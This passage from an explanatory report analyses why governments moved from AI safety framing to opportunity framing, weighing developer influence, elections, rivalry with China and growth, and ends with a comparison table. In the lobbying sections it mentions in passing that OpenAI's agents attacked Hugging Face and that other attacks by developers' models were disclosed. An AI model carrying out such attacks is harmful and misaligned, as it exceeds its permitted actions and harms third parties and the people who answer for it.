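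Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went well beyond what the executives had proposed. She agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted that to be "a condition of the sale". Smith told the same summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread more quickly, especially in the global South.

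Small countries had acted without waiting for the companies or the great powers. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's transport minister credited with influencing the Barbados summit, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. None of these countries has a leading frontier developer to listen to or protect. If lobbying by developers were the main cause of changes in official language, these countries should have been among the last to change theirs.

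### Why the test is not clean

The executives spoke after several months of alarming events. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had since disclosed other attacks by their models. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) gives both the resignation and the July attack as background. Officials could read about the attacks themselves, so if Macron and Amodei both became more worried after July, one need not have persuaded the other.

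The companies may also have been following politicians. Amodei published his essay 52 days before the American midterms, and members of Congress had demanded action the day before the essay appeared. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that the industry might avoid a harsher crackdown only by publicly promising restraint. On that reading, a change among politicians caused the change among executives, which is the reverse of the developer explanation.

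The executives' disagreement makes the comparison harder still. With Amodei, Altman and Musk on one side and Zuckerberg and Huang on the other, almost any government response would match what some company wanted. Trump's first reaction could be described as following Nvidia and Macron's as following Anthropic, so a match is weak evidence that officials followed the companies.

The UN also had its own timetable. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December. During the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The executives' call ten days earlier probably raised that number, but most of the growth must have come before it.

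Despite these problems, the responses show that a warning from most of the leading developers was not enough to make a government adopt safety framing, even with recent attacks to support it. Every government saw the same incidents and heard the same call in the same week, but they responded very differently.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken towards them. If Congress passes a law, researchers could compare its wording with Amodei's, which would be a better test of influence than the timing of speeches.

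An earlier warning offers a cleaner comparison because no comparable run of incidents or imminent American election came with it, and the other developers did not join Amodei in a call to slow down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that on 26 January 2026 he published an essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. He spoke at the New Delhi summit on 19 February, and the governments there endorsed a declaration without the word "risk". Diplomats had probably settled much of that text before January, and one executive is easier to ignore than several. Still, the governments' joint message stayed the same after his public warning and his appearance at the summit.

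## Elections, rivalry with China and the search for growth

Governments worried about China and slow growth in both 2023 and 2025. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Sunak and von der Leyen both faced weak economies when they quoted the warning about extinction. Neither worry can by itself explain why leaders stressed danger in 2023 and opportunity in 2025. The effect of elections is easier to test, because elections happen on known dates.

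### Where leaders changed and where they stayed

At first glance, elections seem to explain three of the four main cases. The US government changed its message within days of Trump's return, and the UK government changed its message after Labour won, while Macron stayed in office and kept presenting AI as an opportunity. The European Commission is the exception, because von der Leyen kept her post but shifted her focus from the risk of extinction to competitiveness. She gave her first speech that clearly put opportunity first five months before the European elections.

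The election explains Britain's shift less well, because Labour had promised stricter rules and a Conservative minister, Viscount Camrose, had already wanted a more balanced tone.

American voters had not pressed for a change of message. Fortune reported in July 2024 that AI was not yet a top concern for them. The election mattered because it put people with different allies and enemies in charge of the government, and they could act quickly. The head of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune that agencies froze work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump repealed Biden's order.

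The American election may also have affected other governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the Paris summit was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities". That may explain some of the Paris statement's weakness on safety, since EU governments endorsed it three months after Trump's victory. The election can't explain the wider agenda at Seoul, von der Leyen's Davos speech or Macron's position, which all came before it.

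### Party and office in 33 parliaments

There is much more evidence on whether a politician's party, or being in government, affects how they talk about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for a deliberately broad set of terms related to AI and automation, in many languages, and found 19,411 possible matches. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read each match and keep those that connected AI to work. This left 5,317 speeches, or about one in 285 of all those collected.

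The model also labelled whether each speaker treated AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. It was not given the speaker's party family or whether the party was in government. To check the first step, which identified speeches about AI and work, a researcher read 538 speeches, and the model's labels matched the researcher's on 97.8% of them. On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, the match with a second reader's labels fell to 85.8%.

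Party families differed widely. Among radical-left speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat and fewer than a third as an opportunity. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often. Chueri and Törnberg were struck that the radical right mostly talked about AI as mainstream conservatives did, even though it draws support from workers whose jobs are exposed to automation.

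Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and favour investment, and less likely to describe it as a threat and favour regulation. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the gap between party families. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that governments have reason to present AI as useful and manageable because they are responsible for the economy and for modernising public services.

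In Britain, Sunak and Starmer differed in the opposite way to what one would expect from their party families. Sunak, whose party family usually stresses opportunity, quoted a warning about extinction. Starmer talked mostly about benefits, although his party family is evenly divided. Being in government explains Labour's change better. In opposition, Kyle attacked Sunak for inaction, and as a minister he promoted growth. But Sunak was already prime minister when he turned to safety, so being in office doesn't explain both changes.

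The study covers only AI and work, so it would exclude a speech about biological weapons or loss of control unless the speaker also connected AI to jobs. If a parliament lost interest in extinction but worried more about unemployment, the data would show a growing concern with threats. The comparison between governing and opposition parties is a correlation. Chueri and Törnberg did not isolate what happens when the same party moves from opposition into government, so they cannot conclude that taking office changes what politicians say.

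They tracked attention to AI and found that the share of all speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. They did not measure a shift from threat to opportunity over time, and their party comparisons adjust for the year, which removes differences between years.

Their categories also differ from safety and opportunity. About 15% of what they classed as threat was about falling behind in the AI economy. Starmer used the fear of falling behind as a reason to move quickly on AI, so a speech like his could count partly as threat in their data.

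### Why DeepSeek alarmed governments

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes it as roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model's weights and run it themselves.

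DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. A later paper put the cost of the reinforcement-learning stage, in which R1 learned to reason, at about $294,000. Stanford researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had cost about $79 million. DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported, and analysts later doubted them. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French institute IFRI, Pajot (2025) called R1 "less a revolution than a significant optimization of existing technologies".

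Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting the company's value by about $600 billion.

Governments worried instead about whether American export controls could slow Chinese AI. The United States had limited China's access to advanced chips, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites its rules from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Because of these limits, many people had doubted that a Chinese company could build a frontier model. According to the EU's security research institute, EUISS, DeepSeek made up for its shortage of computing power with a more efficient model, which called the American strategy into question. If export controls could not preserve the American lead, officials would have to rely more on building faster.

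Some officials also saw the product itself as a security risk. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) noted that R1 refused to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors, and that the US Navy had banned DeepSeek's app on "security and ethical" grounds. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February, and the Czech government adopted a similar ban in July.

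The first political reactions to DeepSeek's release were surprisingly cheerful. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry but also called cheaper AI "a positive" (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). The News Agents reported that Britain's government was "excited". According to IPS Journal, officials in Brussels hoped that a less settled market might still give Europe a chance. European companies also welcomed DeepSeek, but CSIS's *DeepSeek* described concern among data protection regulators.

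Two weeks later Kyle sounded more worried. In Milmo (2025), *West must take lead in AI race, warns UK technology secretary*, he says that "western, liberal, democratic" countries must lead the race. In a speech at Munich that week, he called on "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership and also warned about losing control of AI. For him, competing with China was a reason to talk about both safety and opportunity.

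### Opportunity and rivalry before DeepSeek

DeepSeek came too late to have started the change. Macron, von der Leyen, the Senate working group and Starmer had all made opportunity-led statements before R1 was released. Trump repealed Biden's order on the day of the release. The release at first "received limited attention" because it coincided with the inauguration, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry* (2025). Trump presented the Stargate investment the next day and signed his order on AI dominance two days after that. The market fell on the following Monday. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the administration "appears to have been blindsided", which suggests that its policy that week was not a response to DeepSeek.

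Rob Reich named DeepSeek as one of three causes of the new mood in Paris and told Stanford HAI that it was "intensifying the focus on geopolitical competition". "Intensifying" is probably the right word, since DeepSeek gave officials a vivid example for an argument they were already making.

The wider fear of China is much older, and it coexisted with safety framing. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman proposed licensing, the Democratic senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studies that hearing and five others from 2023 and 2024, and argues that company witnesses linked light regulation to American values before senators did. Her examples don't quite establish that order. Her clearest company quotation about keeping the American lead is from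 William Dally of Nvidia, who is listed as a witness at the third hearing, after Coons spoke at the first.

Biden's officials had the same concern. His safety order of October 2023 also called for a memorandum on national security, which the White House (2024) said was meant to "maintain our edge over rivals" while building "effective safeguards". Jake Sullivan (2024), Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024. He warned that America's rivals were "in a persistent quest to leapfrog our military and intelligence capabilities", as the German broadcaster DW reported. According to an account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China", which suggests that this fear was even stronger in private.

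The geopolitical explanation for the shift from safety to opportunity has a serious problem. Rivalry with China gave both Biden and Trump a reason to promote American AI, but it did not determine whether they would also regulate it.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, on 16 July 2026. Taboga calculated that the S&P 500 lost 1.5% around this release, as it had around the earlier Chinese one. This time, governments' language did not move towards opportunity: Macron issued the Paris Call and Trump softened his opposition to guardrails. This is rough evidence against the idea that visible Chinese progress pushes governments towards opportunity.

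The two episodes differed. Moonshot charged much more than DeepSeek had, and Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while other Chinese AI companies lost the most. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face that July, which gave governments a separate reason to talk about safety. The second episode is therefore evidence against the idea that any Chinese advance is enough to turn governments from safety to opportunity, but not against rivalry as one influence among several.

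### How China talked about the race

China was the country under export controls, yet its public language did not follow the American shift away from safety. This suggests that rivalry alone does not make governments stop talking about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He wrote for RUSI that China had also set up an AI safety association with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and its experts called in Paris for cooperation on reducing risk.

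The Chinese government's public statements may not reveal its intentions, and a country that is behind has an interest in asking the leading country to slow down and cooperate. But the explanation being tested is also about public statements. American officials were responding partly to what they believed about China, which was not necessarily what Chinese leaders had said.

### Two kinds of economic argument

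British and European leaders both presented AI as a cure for economic weakness, but they described different problems. British ministers talked mostly about living standards. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek's release, Kyle told MPs that the government would use AI to "rebuild our broken public services" (UK Parliament, 2025). He promised "good jobs that put more money in working people's pockets" in the version of the statement repeated in the Lords (Kyle, 2025, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*). At Munich he said that AI could help to end taxes that were "just too high".

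European officials talked more about their position relative to other powers. In Paris, von der Leyen answered people who thought Europe had already lost to the United States and China by saying that "the AI race is far from being over", Euronews reported. The Commission's Competitiveness Compass, a strategy built on Draghi's report and published on 28 January 2025, called for the EU to lead in AI, according to Social Europe's *China’s DeepSeek Is Changing the AI Race*. IPS Journal described a broader hope in Brussels that catching up in AI would help with slow growth, failing public services and even the climate crisis.

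For Europe, the growth and geopolitical explanations are hard to separate, because building European AI was a way both to grow and to avoid depending on the United States or China. The rival was often the United States. In its last weeks, the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips to several EU countries. EU AI Policy Monitor's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0* reported that two commissioners expressed concern and that Poland was particularly upset. Bruegel's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025) predicted that AI would split into American and Chinese camps, leaving Europe with a difficult choice between them.

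This mixture of arguments was common elsewhere. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, competitiveness and innovation made up 38% of what speakers said about AI's opportunities for work, while productivity, new jobs and relief from labour shortages made up 35%. The researchers used an exploratory method to group these topics, so the closeness of the two shares matters more than the exact figures.

Ministers promoted growth even in an official report on AI's dangers. Their foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, says that AI can "grow our economies, modernise our public services, and improve lives". It also calls AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", the phrase Starmer used in his launch speech. The ministers still argued that nobody would adopt AI without safety.

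The main weakness of the growth explanation is timing. Growth was weak both before and after governments changed their approach to AI, so some other event must have made the problem urgent. In Britain that event was plausibly the election. In Brussels it may have been preparation for von der Leyen's second term, though her Davos speech came early for that.

Slow growth is an even weaker explanation for the promotion of AI in the United States. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), Sullivan said that the American economy had outgrown other advanced economies over three decades. He also worried about inequality, the middle class and a weaker industrial base, so American politicians had economic reasons other than slow growth to promote AI.

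### Governments that had never put safety first

The shift from safety to opportunity may not have happened in much of Africa, where governments may never have prioritised safety. It can look worldwide because so many governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI made from 2023 to 2026 by the African Union and ten countries: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia.

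The researchers rated each government's emphasis on development and on safety. They rated the African Union and every country except Morocco "high" on development. Morocco, rated "medium" on development and "high" on safety, was the only one to stress safety more. Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda paid little attention to risk. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

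Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were represented at Bletchley, but in their own statements they put development first. When they discussed risk, they and the other African governments mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs. They said very little about advanced systems escaping control or about a few companies and states gaining too much power. Signing a summit text evidently did not reliably show what a government would stress in its own statements.

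Iluobe and Selvan also read national AI strategies from thirteen countries and the African Union. Of the nine countries that appear in both collections, four rated lower on safety in their statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa rated higher. Ethiopia had the largest drop, from "medium-high" in its strategy to "low" in its statement. Iluobe and Selvan point out that strategies often contain ambitious language that governments never act on, but the difference also suggests that some leaders leave discussion of the risks to documents written by their officials.

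The evidence is thin, with only about three statements for each government. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions where AI was the main subject, and left out some material because of language. They gave each government one rating for the whole period, so a government that put safety first in 2023 and development first in 2025 would not stand out. They also want African governments to take safety more seriously, and they based the ratings on their own reading. Still, the high scores for development are so uniform that somewhat stricter or looser rating would probably not reverse the pattern.

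This comparison gives some support to the growth explanation. Governments with urgent needs in health, education and electricity generally talked about AI as a way to meet them, even without a new party in government, a Chinese breakthrough or a lead to protect. Iluobe and Selvan think that scarce resources are only part of the reason, because disinformation and surveillance are already harming people in Africa. Citing other research, they also suggest that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize, but their collection of statements cannot test that idea.

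### Which explanation fits which case

The table rates how well each explanation fits what the government said and when. "Good" means both the timing and the stated reasons fit, and "partial" means only one does or the evidence is mixed.

| Case | Elections | Rivalry with China | Weak growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's White House, 2023–24: safety stayed prominent | Good: no handover and little change | Poor: it feared China and kept its safety rules | Good: a strong economy and little change |
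| Senate working group, May 2024: innovation first | Poor: no handover had taken place | Partial: Schumer wanted American dominance in AI, but the fear of China was not new | Poor: the economy was strong |
| Trump's White House, January 2025: dominance replaced safety | Good: Trump had promised the repeal | Partial: it explains the talk of dominance but not the repeal | Poor: the economy was strong |
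| Britain, 2024–25: growth replaced extinction | Partial: a new party, but one that had promised stricter rules | Partial: ministers spoke of a race, but the plan predates DeepSeek | Good: a government elected on growth commissioned the plan |
| European Commission, 2024–25: competitiveness replaced extinction | Poor: the same president changed her message before the elections | Partial: the United States was a rival too | Partial: it fits the reasons given better than the timing |
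| France, 2023–25: opportunity throughout | Good: the same president and little change | Partial: Macron wanted champions to rival American as well as Chinese companies | Partial: he promised investment, but mostly spoke of catching up |
| South Korea, 2023–24: innovation beside safety | Poor: the same president throughout | Partial: officials wanted a higher rank more than they feared losing one | Partial: Yoon called innovation a growth engine |
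| African governments, 2023–26: mostly development first | Not tested: the study did not measure change | Poor: they had no lead to lose | Good: they presented AI as a route to development |

Elections are the weakest explanation for the European Commission's shift, because von der Leyen changed her message before anyone had voted and while keeping her job. Rivalry with China explains the Biden White House's policy least well. Biden's government had more reason than any other to fear losing its lead, but it responded by restricting China's access to chips while continuing to regulate American developers. The search for growth is least convincing as an explanation for the shift under Trump, because the United States had the strongest economy of the four and still made the sharpest turn.
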